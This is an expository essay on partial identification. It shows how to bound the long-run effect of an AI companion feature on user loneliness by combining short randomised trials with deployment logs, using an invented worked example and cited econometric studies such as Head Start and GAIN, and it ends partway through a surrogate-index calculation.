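# Bounding the long-run effects of a deployed AI system from short trials and deployment logs under unmeasured confounding

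## What do a short trial and deployment logs each leave unknown?

The long-run effect of an AI system on its users is the difference between how they fare months after they start using it, in loneliness, skill at work or mental health, for example, and how the same people would have fared without it. Researchers usually have two kinds of evidence for estimating it. In a randomised trial, they choose at random who gets the system and then measure both groups, typically for a few weeks. Deployment logs are the records a running product accumulates, linked to surveys or other outcome data. They can span a year or more, but they cover people who decided for themselves whether to use the system.

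Economists have long faced this problem when studying schools and job training, and they developed most of the methods for dealing with it. Chen and Ritzwoller (2023), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, give the example of a trial that offers free college tuition to high-achieving students from low-income families. Such a trial soon shows whether more of them apply and enrol, but it takes years to find out whether more of them finish a degree, which may matter more to a government weighing the scheme. Few researchers wait that long. Chen and Ritzwoller cite a review of experiments in early childhood education that found only one randomised evaluation reporting long-term effects on employment. They also note that engineers at Twitter have used one of the economists' methods to estimate how changes to the platform affect later engagement.

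### Potential outcomes and confounding

Let D = 1 if a person uses the system and D = 0 if not. Let S be the short-term outcome, which can be measured during a trial, and Y the long-term outcome, which occurs too late for the trial to measure. Each person has two potential long-term outcomes, Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it, and two potential short-term outcomes, S(1) and S(0), defined the same way. The long-term effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the deployed population, meaning everyone who could use the system in ordinary life. When Y is a yes-or-no outcome, this average is P(Y(1)=1) − P(Y(0)=1), the difference between two rates.

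Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, so nobody can observe the system's effect on an individual. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) also doubt that an outcome that never happened exists at all. That objection is less of a problem for an average effect, which requires only the average outcome if everyone had the system and the average outcome if nobody did. Dawid and Senn agree that experiments can provide both.

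Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, treats this as a missing-data problem, because we don't observe the outcome a person would have had under the option they did not take. If access to the system is randomised, the two groups are alike on average in everything that preceded assignment, recorded or not, so the outcomes of one group can stand in for the missing outcomes of the other. Manski thinks an ideal trial, in which everyone complies and nobody drops out, may be the only setting where scientists agree that this substitution is credible.

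When people choose for themselves, the substitution goes wrong if something affects both the choice and the outcome, which is called confounding. Job training is a standard example. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (Kawato, 2026) points out that workers may enrol because their earnings prospects are poor, and their low earnings afterwards then make the training look worse than it was. Something similar could easily happen with an AI companion, because a person who has just lost a partner may be more likely to start talking to an AI companion and also more likely to be lonely a year later whether or not they do. Analysts can compare people of the same age or with the same past usage, which removes the confounding captured by those recorded traits. If no log records the bereavement, the confounding it causes can remain, and this is called unmeasured confounding.

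### What each source contains

Write X for the recorded traits, measured before anyone uses the system. The two sources then look like this:

| | Use (D) | Short-term outcome (S) | Long-term outcome (Y) | Recorded traits (X) | Who settles D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trial | yes | yes | no | yes | chance |
| Deployment logs | yes | yes | yes | yes | the person |

The two sources normally contain different people, though Kawato compares several other layouts. Kawato notes that one family of methods does not need the treatment variable D in the observational data, but requires assuming that the short-term outcome carries all the relevant information about the treatment.

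Two assumptions let an analyst combine the trial data with the deployment logs. Under random assignment, chance alone determined who got the system in the trial. Under external validity, people with the same recorded traits have the same distribution of potential outcomes in the trial and in the deployed population. Obradović (2025), in *Identification of Long-Term Treatment Effects via Temporal Links, Observational, and Experimental Data*, states both assumptions formally and warns that in real trials some people also ignore their assignment. In the trial of the American preschool programme Head Start that Obradović reanalyses, 16.2% of participants did so. The same could happen in an AI trial, since a participant can leave a feature switched off.

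### A running example

The following product, trial and logs are invented. An AI assistant has an optional companion mode, in which it chats like a friend and remembers personal details. Half of the people with the assistant turn the mode on (D = 1, "users" from here on) and half leave it off ("non-users"). S = 1 means a high loneliness score at week 4, and Y = 1 means a high score at month 12. There are no recorded traits to adjust for. The logs give these rates:

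| Deployment logs | Users (D = 1) | Non-users (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High loneliness at week 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| High loneliness at month 12, among those with S = 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| High loneliness at month 12, among those with S = 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The company also ran a four-week trial on people drawn from the same population, and everyone complied. At week 4, 30% of participants with the mode had high loneliness, compared with 25% of those without it. The example treats all these figures as exact, as if the samples were unlimited, and assumes that the trial results hold for the whole population.

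The raw short-term difference in the logs is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. For month 12, each group's overall rate is an average over its lonely and less lonely members at week 4:

- Users: 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.36
- Non-users: 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18

The raw long-term difference is therefore 0.18. The trial's estimate of the short-term effect is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, a quarter of the short-term difference in the logs.

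Estimates from real data can differ more sharply than this. *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2020) compares small school classes with regular ones in two sources. In Project STAR, a randomised trial in Tennessee, small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.181 on the paper's scale. In New York school records, pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower than other pupils in third grade, and 0.183 lower in eighth grade, a year the trial data did not cover. One explanation is that New York pupils differ from Tennessee pupils, so the trial lacks external validity. The other is confounding, because New York may put pupils who are likely to test poorly into smaller classes. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Athey and colleagues assume it is confounding. In *The Experimental Selection Correction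 Estimator* (2025), they found that controlling for recorded traits left the observational estimates unchanged, so if confounding is the explanation, it comes from something the records omit.

### Recovering the missing short-term rates

At week 4, the trial and the logs together yield more than either does separately. The population consists of users and non-users in equal halves. If everyone had the companion mode, the overall rate of high loneliness would be the average of the two halves:

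P(S(1)=1) = 0.5 × (users' rate with the mode) + 0.5 × (non-users' rate with the mode)

The trial gives the left side, 0.30. The logs give the users' rate with the mode, 0.40, because users did have it. Since 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20, 20% of non-users would have been lonely at week 4 had they turned the mode on.

The same step gives the rate users would have had without the mode. The trial's rate without the mode is 0.25 and non-users had 0.20, so the users' rate would have been 0.30, because 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20.

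| High loneliness at week 4 | With the mode | Without the mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 0.40 (logs) | 0.30 (recovered) | 0.10 |
| Non-users | 0.20 (recovered) | 0.20 (logs) | 0.00 |
| Everyone | 0.30 (trial) | 0.25 (trial) | 0.05 |

Half of the raw difference of 0.20 is the effect of the mode on the people who chose it. The other half would exist without the mode, because those users would then have had a rate of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for non-users. On average, the mode would have made no difference to the people who left it off, which neither the trial nor the logs could have shown alone.

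Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give a more extreme example, also invented. In a trial of a drug, 49% of patients survive with it and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. Once the drug is on sale, 70% of each sex take it. Of those who take it, 27% of women and 70% of men survive. Of those who decline it, 70% of each sex survive. By the same subtraction, every woman who declined the drug would have survived on it, and every man who declined it would have died on it. Since the trial results are the same for both sexes, this difference comes entirely from adding the record of what people chose.

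The subtraction relies on what Mueller and Pearl call consistency: a person who chooses the drug has the same outcome as if a trial had assigned it to them. They concede that clinicians rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a study creates its own fears and expectations. The problem seems at least as serious for companion software, since someone who seeks out a chatty companion on a bad evening may respond differently from someone whom a researcher has told to switch one on. Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's use of such results "dangerously misguided", but they accept the underlying arithmetic. Combining trial and observational data does recover how outcomes vary with what people would have chosen, provided that people in the observational data got the treatment they wanted. Dawid and Senn object to basing individual treatment decisions on this, and they doubt that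 the required assumptions often hold.

### Why neither source settles month 12

The recovery worked because the trial supplied the two overall rates at week 4. At month 12 there are no such rates. Write a for the share of non-users who would have had high loneliness at month 12 with the mode, and b for the share of users who would have had it without the mode. Filling in what the logs do contain gives

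long-term effect = (0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × a) − (0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.09 + (a − b)/2

and neither source contains a or b.

An analyst who trusts the logs sets a = 0.36 and b = 0.18. This assumes that non-users would have fared as users did if they had had the mode, and that users would have fared as non-users did without it. The formula then returns the raw difference, 0.18. At week 4, the same assumption would put the non-users' rate with the mode at 0.40, but the recovered figure is 0.20. An error that large leaves little reason to trust the assumption at month 12, though it doesn't show how large the error would be by then. The confounding may fade as the bereaved recover, or some slower difference between the groups may begin to matter only after the trial ends.

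Extrapolating from the trial to month 12 is no safer. The crudest method assumes that the effect of 0.05 persists. A more careful method scales that effect by the association between early and late loneliness in the logs. In both groups, people who were lonely at week 4 have a month-12 rate 0.40 higher than people who were not, so an early effect of 0.05 would become 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. This calculation omits any effect of the mode that does not show in loneliness at week 4. For example, people might let friendships lapse over the spring while feeling fine in week 4. The calculation also treats the association in the logs as causal, though a long-standing illness could produce both early and late loneliness.

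In the logs, among people who were equally lonely at week 4, users do worse at month 12 than non-users by 0.10 (0.60 against 0.50, and 0.20 against 0.10). Every number in the example is consistent with two explanations. The mode may do harm that takes months to appear, or users could have been more vulnerable all along in a way that week-4 loneliness does not capture.

Obradović's notation locates the gap. The temporal link is the average long-term outcome Y(d) among people with a given short-term outcome S(d). With the mode on, the long-term rate for everyone is

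P(Y(1)=1) = 0.30 × (link at S(1) = 1) + 0.70 × (link at S(1) = 0)

and the formula without the mode has the same shape, with weights 0.25 and 0.75. The trial supplies the weights. The links have to cover the whole population, and the logs give them only for people who chose the option in question: 0.60 and 0.20 come from users alone. Athey and colleagues prove the general point, that random assignment and external validity are not enough to pin the long-term effect down to one number.

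### What it means to report a range

More data would not help, because it reduces only sampling error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people. With 1,000 people in each arm of the trial, chance variation in who landed in which arm would leave a 95% confidence interval for the short-term effect of about 0.01 to 0.09. With 100,000 in each arm, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.046 to 0.054. The logs of a popular product might cover ten million people and fix the raw long-term difference of 0.18 to within 0.001, but they would still contain no observation of a or b.

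The remaining gap is an identification problem, meaning that it would persist even if the analyst knew the exact distribution of the data. Manski credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising the distinction between identification and sampling uncertainty in 1949. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which sampling uncertainty vanishes as the sample grows but the identification gap stays the same width. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that only a different and better kind of data reduces such a gap. Following the trial's participants to month 12 would provide such data, but collecting another million log entries would not. The class-size figures show that a precise estimate can still mislead. The standard error, a measure of chance variation, was 0.029 for the trial estimate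 and 0.002 for the New York third-grade comparison. If Athey and colleagues are right about the confounding, the far more precise estimate has the wrong sign.

An analyst can work out every value of the effect that fits the data. Week 4 is a useful example because the answer is available to check against. If the company had only the logs, it would calculate the rate of high loneliness with the mode on for everyone as 0.5 × 0.40 plus half of the unknown rate that non-users would have with the mode on. That unknown rate lies between 0 and 1, so the overall rate lies between 0.20 and 0.70. The width of this range, 0.50, is the share of people whose outcome with the mode is missing, and it stays at 0.50 however many people the logs cover. The trial replaces this range with a single figure inside it, 0.30.

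Econometricians call such a range the identified set, or bounds. The bounds are sharp if no narrower range follows from the same data and assumptions. They differ from a confidence interval, which expresses sampling error. With finite samples, the ends of the identified set need confidence intervals of their own. The data give no reason to prefer the midpoint to any other value in the range. In the companion example, if a = 0.18 and b = 0.36, the mode makes no difference on average at month 12. If b is 0.50 instead, the long-term effect is −0.07, and the mode protects people. Both pairs of values fit the trial and the logs as well as the pair that yields an effect of 0.18.

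One objection to reporting a range is that it can be too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran backed away from his own earlier worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers for this reason in the 1970s. Manski's reply to this sort of complaint is that a single number from the same data is more precise only because it rests on an assumption that readers may not share. He calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility: an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. An analyst who reports 0.18 for the companion mode has assumed particular values for a and b, whether or not the write-up mentions them. An analyst who reports a range has to state the assumption behind it, and a reader who rejects that assumption can use the wider range that doesn't depend on it.

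## How far does a short trial narrow the range if nothing else is assumed?

A short trial does not narrow the range for the effect at month 12 at all, even though it replaced a range of 0.20 to 0.70 with a single figure at week 4. Obradović proved the general result, and the companion example is small enough to check by hand.

### The range from the logs alone

The logs leave two shares unknown: a, the non-users' month-12 rate with the mode on, and b, the users' rate with it off. An analyst who refuses to guess at either can still use the fact that a share lies between 0 and 1:

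- With the mode on for everyone, the rate is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × a, which lies between 0.18 and 0.68.
- With the mode off for everyone, the rate is 0.5 × b + 0.5 × 0.18, which lies between 0.09 and 0.59.

The effect is lowest when the rate with the mode is at its minimum and the rate without it is at its maximum, which gives 0.18 − 0.59 = −0.41. It is highest in the opposite case, 0.68 − 0.09 = 0.59. Economists call these worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds, after a 1990 paper by Manski. They are sharp because the logs are compatible with every combination of a and b.

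The effect could be at either end of the range only in a strange population. For it to be 0.59, every non-user would have to become very lonely with the mode, and no user could be lonely without it. Probably nobody believes that, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how non-users would respond to the mode.

The range always has a width of 1. Let p be the share of users, y₁ their long-term rate and y₀ the rate among non-users. Then

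lowest effect = p·y₁ − (1 − p)·y₀ − p

highest effect = p·y₁ − (1 − p)·y₀ + (1 − p)

and the difference between them is (1 − p) + p = 1. Each person has exactly one missing outcome, and it could be anything from 0 to 1. If only 5% of people used the mode, the logs would fix the rate without it to within 0.05, but the rate with it only to within 0.95. Before anyone looks at data, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the logs halve the range.

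The range always includes zero, because any logs are compatible with each person's missing outcome being the same as the one in the logs. In that case, the people who were lonely would have been lonely either way, the rest would not have been lonely in either case, and the effect would be zero for everybody.

Restricting the population or splitting it into subgroups does not narrow the range. Among users alone, the effect is 0.36 − b, which lies between −0.64 and 0.36. If we split people by age or past usage, the range still has width 1 in every subgroup, and so does the range for the average over subgroups.

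In Obradović's Head Start estimates, the worst-case range has a width of 1 for each of seven yes-or-no outcomes. The effect on the chance of finishing high school, for example, lies between −0.525 and 0.475. For average earnings, the range runs from a loss of about $111,000 to a gain of about $131,000, in a sample whose earnings averaged about $22,000. Without any ceiling on the outcome, the range would be infinite.

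### What changes when the trial is added

In Proposition 1, Obradović assumes random assignment and external validity. The trial and the logs together then allow exactly the same long-term effects as the logs alone, unless the analyst also restricts the temporal links. For the companion mode, the range stays at −0.41 to 0.59. So if someone combines a short trial with logs and reports a narrower range for the long-term effect than the logs alone allow, they must have made an assumption about the links, whether or not they mention it.

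The reason becomes clear from what the trial adds about non-users. Together with the logs, it showed that 20% of them would have had high loneliness at week 4 with the mode on. Their month-12 rate with the mode is therefore

a = 0.20 × (rate among that 20%) + 0.80 × (rate among the other 80%)

Neither source has data on the two rates in brackets, because the non-users in the logs never had the mode and the researchers stopped following the trial participants after four weeks. The value of a is 0 if both rates are 0 and 1 if both are 1. If the trial's figure were 5% or 90% instead of 20%, the weights would change, but a could still be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true of b, whose weights are 0.30 and 0.70.

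The trial does narrow the links themselves. With the mode on, 30% of the population would have high loneliness at week 4, made up of 20% who are users and 10% who are not. Of those users, 60% had high loneliness at month 12, which is 12% of the population. The non-users among them could add anything from nothing to another 10%. The link is therefore between 0.12/0.30 = 0.40 and 0.22/0.30 = 0.73. With the logs alone, it could have been anywhere from 0.17 to 0.89. The same calculation gives all four links:

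| Group | Share of population | Lowest link | Highest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely at week 4 with the mode | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Not lonely at week 4 with the mode | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Lonely at week 4 without the mode | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Not lonely at week 4 without the mode | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Multiplying each link by its share and adding up gives the same ranges as before, apart from rounding, of 0.18 to 0.68 with the mode and 0.09 to 0.59 without it. The trial sorts the non-users into two groups by their early response, but any number of people in either group might still be lonely at month 12. The narrower links help only when an assumption connects them to each other or to the rates in the logs.

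A larger trial would not narrow the worst-case range. Measuring more at week 4 would not narrow it either, because Obradović's result allows S to be a set of measurements. In the Head Start analysis, S consists of maths and reading scores sorted into 400 combinations, and the worst-case ranges are still just as wide. Kawato treats the choice of what to measure as the central problem in designing a short trial and shows that good choices can make the long-term effect possible to determine, but that result also requires conditions on the measurements.

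The trial can still contradict the logs without further assumptions. Lonely users alone make up 20% of the population at week 4, so the rate with the mode on for everyone cannot be below 0.20. A trial rate of 0.15 would mean that external validity or some other basic assumption had failed.

### Why other researchers find the trial informative

Athey and colleagues remark that random assignment and external validity don't settle the long-term effect but still affect the identified set. This appears to contradict Proposition 1. Obradović replies that the remark can hold for quantities that involve short-term potential outcomes, but not for the long-term effect. The July 2025 version of Obradović's paper adds that the remark also fails for every quantity that depends only on Y(1) and Y(0), such as the share of people whom the mode makes lonely at month 12.

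The answer is different when researchers observe the same outcome in both sources, as they do at week 4. Even a perfect trial leaves the share of people who benefit from a treatment uncertain, because each person's outcome is observed either with the treatment or without it, never both. Adding data on what people choose for themselves can narrow the range for that share. In Mueller and Pearl's drug example, the trial alone implies that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of men, and the same range of women. Adding the records of who chose the drug gives exactly 49% for men and 28% for women. *The Identification Power of Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Sakaguchi, 2026) proves that such data do not narrow the range if people's choices are unrelated to their potential outcomes.

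Park and Sasaki (2024), in *The Informativeness of Combined Experimental and Observational Data under Dynamic Selection*, come closer to the month-12 problem. They combine a short trial with long-term observational data and find that adding the trial narrows their range. However, their range is for the effect on "treated survivors", a term from the study of how long people stay unemployed. These are people who would still be out of work in the short term even if they had job training, and the effect is how much the training changes their chance of having a job years later.

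Membership of this group depends on S(1), and the trial supplies information about S(1). The companion mode has a counterpart: the people who would have high loneliness at week 4 with the mode on. Users who were lonely at week 4 belong to the group and make up 20% of the population. The logs do not show which non-users belong. To get the highest possible effect, the analyst makes three suppositions:

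- The group includes every non-user who was not lonely at month 12, which is 41% of the population.
- All of those non-users would have been lonely at month 12 with the mode.
- None of the users in the group would have been lonely without it.

Without the trial, the highest possible effect in this group is (0.12 + 0.41)/(0.20 + 0.41) = 0.87. The trial lowers it to (0.12 + 0.10)/(0.20 + 0.10) = 0.73, because at most 10% of the population can be non-users in this group. The trial also raises the lowest possible effect slightly, from −0.59 to −0.57. The range for the whole population stays at −0.41 to 0.59.

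Park and Sasaki apply their method to GAIN, a Californian job-training programme of the 1980s. The short-term outcome is employment in the first year, and the long-term outcome is employment in the ninth. They add two assumptions in turn. One is latent unconfoundedness, under which the choice of treatment is unrelated to Y(d) among people with the same S(d). The other is that training never leaves anyone jobless who would otherwise have had a job, in either year.

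| Data and assumptions | Effect on treated survivors | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Observational data alone | −0.77 to 0.52 | 1.29 |
| With the trial | −0.73 to 0.43 | 1.16 |
| With the trial and latent unconfoundedness | −0.53 to 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Observational data alone, if training never hurts | 0.01 to 0.51 | 0.50 |
| With the trial, if training never hurts | 0.01 to 0.43 | 0.42 |
| With the trial and both assumptions | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.07 |

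The trial alone narrows the range by about a tenth. Park and Sasaki call a range informative only if it is narrower than 1, and the trial and the observational data do not give such a range unless latent unconfoundedness is also assumed. The lower end is positive only because of the assumption that training never hurts, which raises it to 0.01 even without the trial. Someone studying the companion mode could similarly assume that it never makes anyone lonelier, but that would rule out in advance the harm they set out to look for.

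External validity is also somewhat doubtful for these data. The trial comes from Riverside County, where the programme pushed people to take any job they could get. The observational data come from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, where the programme put more emphasis on building skills, so an effect of "the training" may not mean the same thing in both sources.

### When a narrower range is further from the truth

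Park and Sasaki also calculate what follows if early unemployment does not affect later employment. Combined with the trial and latent unconfoundedness, this assumption gives a single number, −0.02. It is the most precise result in their paper, but the one they trust least, because other research suggests that unemployment reduces a person's later chances of work. It also falls outside the range of 0.01 to 0.08, so unless sampling error explains the discrepancy, at least one of the assumptions behind the two results must be false.

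Obradović's July 2025 version contains a lemma on nested misspecification. If an analyst adopts a false assumption and calculates one range from the logs and another from the logs plus the trial, the second range lies inside the first, because any effect compatible with both sources is compatible with the logs. The narrower range's closest point to the true effect is also in the wider range, so the wider range is at least as close to the truth and may be closer.

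The proof takes one line, but the consequence is uncomfortable, because accurate trial data can make an answer worse. Obradović gives an invented example in which the true effect is 0.20 and latent unconfoundedness is false:

| Data and assumption | Range for the long-term effect |
|---|---|
| Logs, no assumption | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| Logs, latent unconfoundedness | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Logs and trial, latent unconfoundedness | 0.35 |

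If everyone in this population were treated, the average long-term outcome would be 0.50, whatever the early outcome S. Among people who chose treatment, the average is 0.70 for those with S = 1 and 0.40 for those with S = 0. Under the false assumption, the analyst applies these two figures to everyone. With the logs alone, the share of people who would have S(1) = 1 could be anything from 0.30 to 0.80, so the estimated average with treatment lies between 0.49 and 0.64, a range that happens to include the true value. The trial correctly puts the share at 0.70, which gives an average of 0.61. A similar calculation without treatment gives 0.26, when the truth is 0.30. The estimated effect is therefore a single value, 0.35, which is 75% higher than the true effect of 0.20.

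In the example, the assumption alone cut the width from 1 to 0.25, and the trial then removed the rest. Obradović describes the trial's role as amplifying the assumption. If early outcomes did not predict late ones in the logs, latent unconfoundedness would determine the long-term effect without a trial.

Obradović suggests that an analyst who finds an assumption hard to justify may do better to discard the trial data. That advice seems a little odd, since the problem is the assumption. If the analyst drops the assumption instead, Proposition 1 guarantees that keeping the trial does not harm the range for the long-term effect. If the assumption is true, the range contains the true effect both with and without the trial, and the trial can only help. In practice nobody knows whether the assumption is true, so it makes sense to report the range under each assumption both with and without the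 trial. A reader who doubts the assumption can then see how much of the precision depends on combining it with the trial data.

The lemma compares ranges by their closest point to the truth, so it doesn't support reporting the midpoint of a wide range as a best guess. It also doesn't justify preferring wide ranges in general, since the range from −1 to 1 always contains the true effect and is useless. The lemma applies beyond trials too. Obradović notes that researchers more often narrow a range by adding assumptions, and if the range already excludes the truth, each added assumption either leaves it just as far from the truth or moves it further away.

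## What follows from assumptions linking early outcomes to later ones?

A short trial can narrow the range of −0.41 to 0.59 only if the analyst also assumes something about the temporal links. Write m₁(s) for the link at early outcome s with the companion mode on, and m₀(s) for the link with it off. The long-term effect averages these links over the short-term outcomes:

long-term effect = [0.30 × m₁(1) + 0.70 × m₁(0)] − [0.25 × m₀(1) + 0.75 × m₀(0)]

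Obradović proposes two assumptions about the four links. Neither restricts why people choose the mode, whereas most earlier methods for combining the two sources require an assumption about that choice.

### Monotone links and treatment invariance

Links are monotone if worse early outcomes go with worse later ones, on average, whichever option people have. In the companion example, m₁(1) must be at least as high as m₁(0), and m₀(1) at least as high as m₀(0). The assumption restricts only averages, so some people who are lonely at week 4 may still recover. If S contains several measurements, the long-term average must move in the expected direction with each of them while the others stay fixed. The assumption seems easy to accept for loneliness. It would fail if people who felt lonely at week 4 sought help and ended the year better off, on average, than people who had felt fine, which would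 be surprising.

Treatment invariance is a much stronger assumption. It requires m₁(s) = m₀(s), so that people who are lonely at week 4 with the mode have the same average prospects as people who are lonely at week 4 without it. Obradović derives it from a model that García, Heckman and colleagues used for early-childhood programmes:

Y(d) = φ(S(d)) + ε

The assumption is that early skills S(d) produce adult outcomes through a function φ, which is the same with and without the programme, and that the remaining influences ε are unrelated to those skills. This is plausible only if S covers everything through which the programme works. For the companion mode, loneliness at week 4 would have to capture everything the mode has done by then and will do over the next eleven months. One score is unlikely to capture all of this, especially as people can keep the mode on after the trial ends.

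### The two-step calculation

Obradović's method first finds every combination of links and short-term rates that fits the data and the chosen assumption. For each option d and each early outcome s, two constraints apply:

- m_d(s) × P(S(d)=s) ≥ P(Y=1, S=s, D=d)
- (1 − m_d(s)) × P(S(d)=s) ≥ P(Y=0, S=s, D=d)

The right-hand sides come from the logs. The group of people with S(d) = s must contain at least as many people who are lonely at month 12 as the logs show in it, and at least as many who are not. The analyst then computes the long-term effect for every remaining combination and reports the smallest and the largest.

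When everyone in the trial complies, the short-term rates are fixed and the search is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. Obradović proves that the bounds are sharp and that every value between them is possible, provided the assumption allows a closed and convex set of links. Convexity means that if the assumption allows two sets of links, it also allows any mixture of the two. An analyst can add a different assumption as another constraint without proving a new theorem.

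In the companion example, monotonicity does not tighten the bounds of −0.41 and 0.59, because the extreme cases behind them already satisfy it. Within the four link ranges from the previous section, the lowest possible links are in the right order, since 0.09 is below 0.40 with the mode and 0.05 is below 0.20 without it. The highest are too, since 0.66 is below 0.73 and 0.52 is below 0.80. Monotonicity would help only if some of these limits were in the wrong order. Suppose 70% of people in the trial had been lonely at week 4 with the mode. Everyone who was not lonely would then be a user, and such users have a month-12 rate of 0.20 in the logs. Monotonicity would require a rate of at least 0.20 among the other 70%, whereas the constraints alone would allow 0.17.

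Under treatment invariance there is only one link for each early outcome, and it has to lie in both ranges:

- For people lonely at week 4, the overlap of 0.40 to 0.73 and 0.20 to 0.80 is 0.40 to 0.73.
- For people not lonely at week 4, the overlap of 0.09 to 0.66 and 0.05 to 0.52 is 0.09 to 0.52.

If two of these ranges had failed to overlap, the data would have refuted the assumption. With a common link m(s), the formula for the effect simplifies to

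long-term effect = (0.30 − 0.25) × [m(1) − m(0)] = 0.05 × [m(1) − m(0)]

The lowest value is 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.52) = −0.006, and the highest is 0.05 × (0.73 − 0.09) = 0.032. A negative value requires people who were lonely at week 4 to be less lonely at month 12 than everyone else. Monotone links rule this out, so the two assumptions together give a range of 0 to 0.032.

| Assumption | Long-term effect |
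|---|---|
| None | −0.41 to 0.59 |
| Monotone links | −0.41 to 0.59 |
| Treatment invariance | −0.006 to 0.032 |
| Both | 0 to 0.032 |

Most of this precision comes from combining the assumption with the trial. With the logs alone, treatment invariance gives a range of about −0.20 to 0.28. Adding the trial narrows it so much because, with a common link between early and later outcomes, the long-term effect cannot be larger in size than the short-term effect. The mode therefore cannot change the month-12 rate by more than 0.05, whatever the logs contain. If the trial had found no effect at week 4, the long-term effect would have to be zero. For an analyst worried about slow harm, this means that treatment invariance rules out most of that harm by assumption.

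### When participants ignore their assignment

If some participants do not comply, the trial no longer determines the short-term rates, so the search must also cover their possible values. Suppose that, of the people assigned to the companion mode, 16% left it off, 26% used it and were lonely at week 4, and 58% used it and were not lonely. The week-4 loneliness rate if everyone used the mode could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.42, depending on how many of the 16% would have been lonely had they used it. If everyone assigned to go without the mode did so, treatment invariance would give a range of about −0.04 to 0.12, four times as wide as before.

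The calculation is also harder because the formula now multiplies unknown links by unknown rates. Obradović notes that modern solvers can still find the true minimum and maximum. Earlier methods mostly assume that everyone complies.

### Head Start

Obradović applies the method to Head Start, where 16.2% of trial participants did not comply. The trial began in 2002 with 4,667 children aged three and four and followed them only through third grade. Obradović uses the maths and reading scores of 3,540 of them as the short-term outcome. The long-term outcomes come from a survey of 2,535 people who had attended Head Start as children or been eligible for it. About 44% of them had attended.

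For monotone links, Obradović assumes that children with higher scores go on to graduate more often and earn more, and are less likely to experience the other outcomes listed here:

| Long-term outcome | Monotone links | Treatment invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 0.019 to 0.032 | −0.079 to 0.050 |
| Repeated a grade | −0.053 to −0.011 | −0.075 to 0.050 |
| Learning disability | −0.008 to 0.008 | −0.076 to 0.050 |
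| Neither working nor in school | −0.046 to −0.015 | −0.072 to 0.051 |
| Involvement in crime | −0.040 to −0.012 | −0.074 to 0.048 |
| Teenage parenthood | 0.003 to 0.022 | −0.072 to 0.050 |
| Poor health | −0.050 to −0.029 | −0.078 to 0.044 |
| Average yearly earnings | −$3,841 to $1,621 | −$19,413 to $11,583 |

Monotone links determine the direction of six of the eight effects. Five are beneficial, though most of the benefits are smaller than an earlier study comparing siblings suggested. The sixth is an increase in teenage parenthood, which contradicts that study. Treatment invariance determines none of the directions, and Obradović advises caution about those estimates because the trial lacks data on some of the early skills that García and colleagues included in their model.

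Monotonicity narrows ranges of width 1 to a few hundredths here, though it had no effect in the companion example. One reason is that the Head Start scores form 400 combinations, and the possible links rise and fall from one combination to the next. Monotonicity smooths out this variation by raising the lower limit for a high-scoring group to the highest lower limit among the lower-scoring groups.

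But some of the rises and falls are probably noise. With 2,535 people in 400 combinations, the average combination contains about six people, including both those who attended Head Start and those who did not. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the method may produce ranges that are too narrow. The published ends of the range are estimates that do not account for sampling error.

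There is some evidence that the results are fragile. In the July 2025 version of Obradović's paper, monotone links gave a single value of 0.024 for finishing high school and a range for earnings from a loss of $7 to a gain of $3,183. The samples for these two outcomes have since grown by only 14 and 13 people, so the estimates probably changed because of how the analysis processes the data. For finishing high school, repeating a grade and poor health, the current estimates under latent unconfoundedness also fall outside the ranges for monotone links. Unless sampling error explains this, at least one of the two assumptions is false.

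### Surrogacy and the surrogate index

Treatment invariance resembles an older test from medicine for surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that among trial participants with the same surrogate value, the treatment should carry no further information about the final outcome. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, give a version that also compares people with the same recorded traits, and they call even that a strong restriction. They mention aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that won accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

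If everyone in a trial complies, Prentice's condition implies treatment invariance. When some people do not comply, the condition also restricts how they may differ from those who do.

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang turned surrogacy into a method that many technology companies now use, the surrogate index. The analyst uses the logs to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term one, applies the prediction to everyone in the trial, and compares the averages of the two arms. The companion logs contain twice as many lonely users as lonely non-users at week 4, so the predicted month-12 rate for a lonely person is (2 × 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.567. For everyone else it is 0.143. The surrogate index then gives

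- with the mode: 0.30 × 0.567 + 0.70 × 0.143 = 0.270
- without the mode: 0.25 × 0.567 + 0.75 × 0.143 = 0.249

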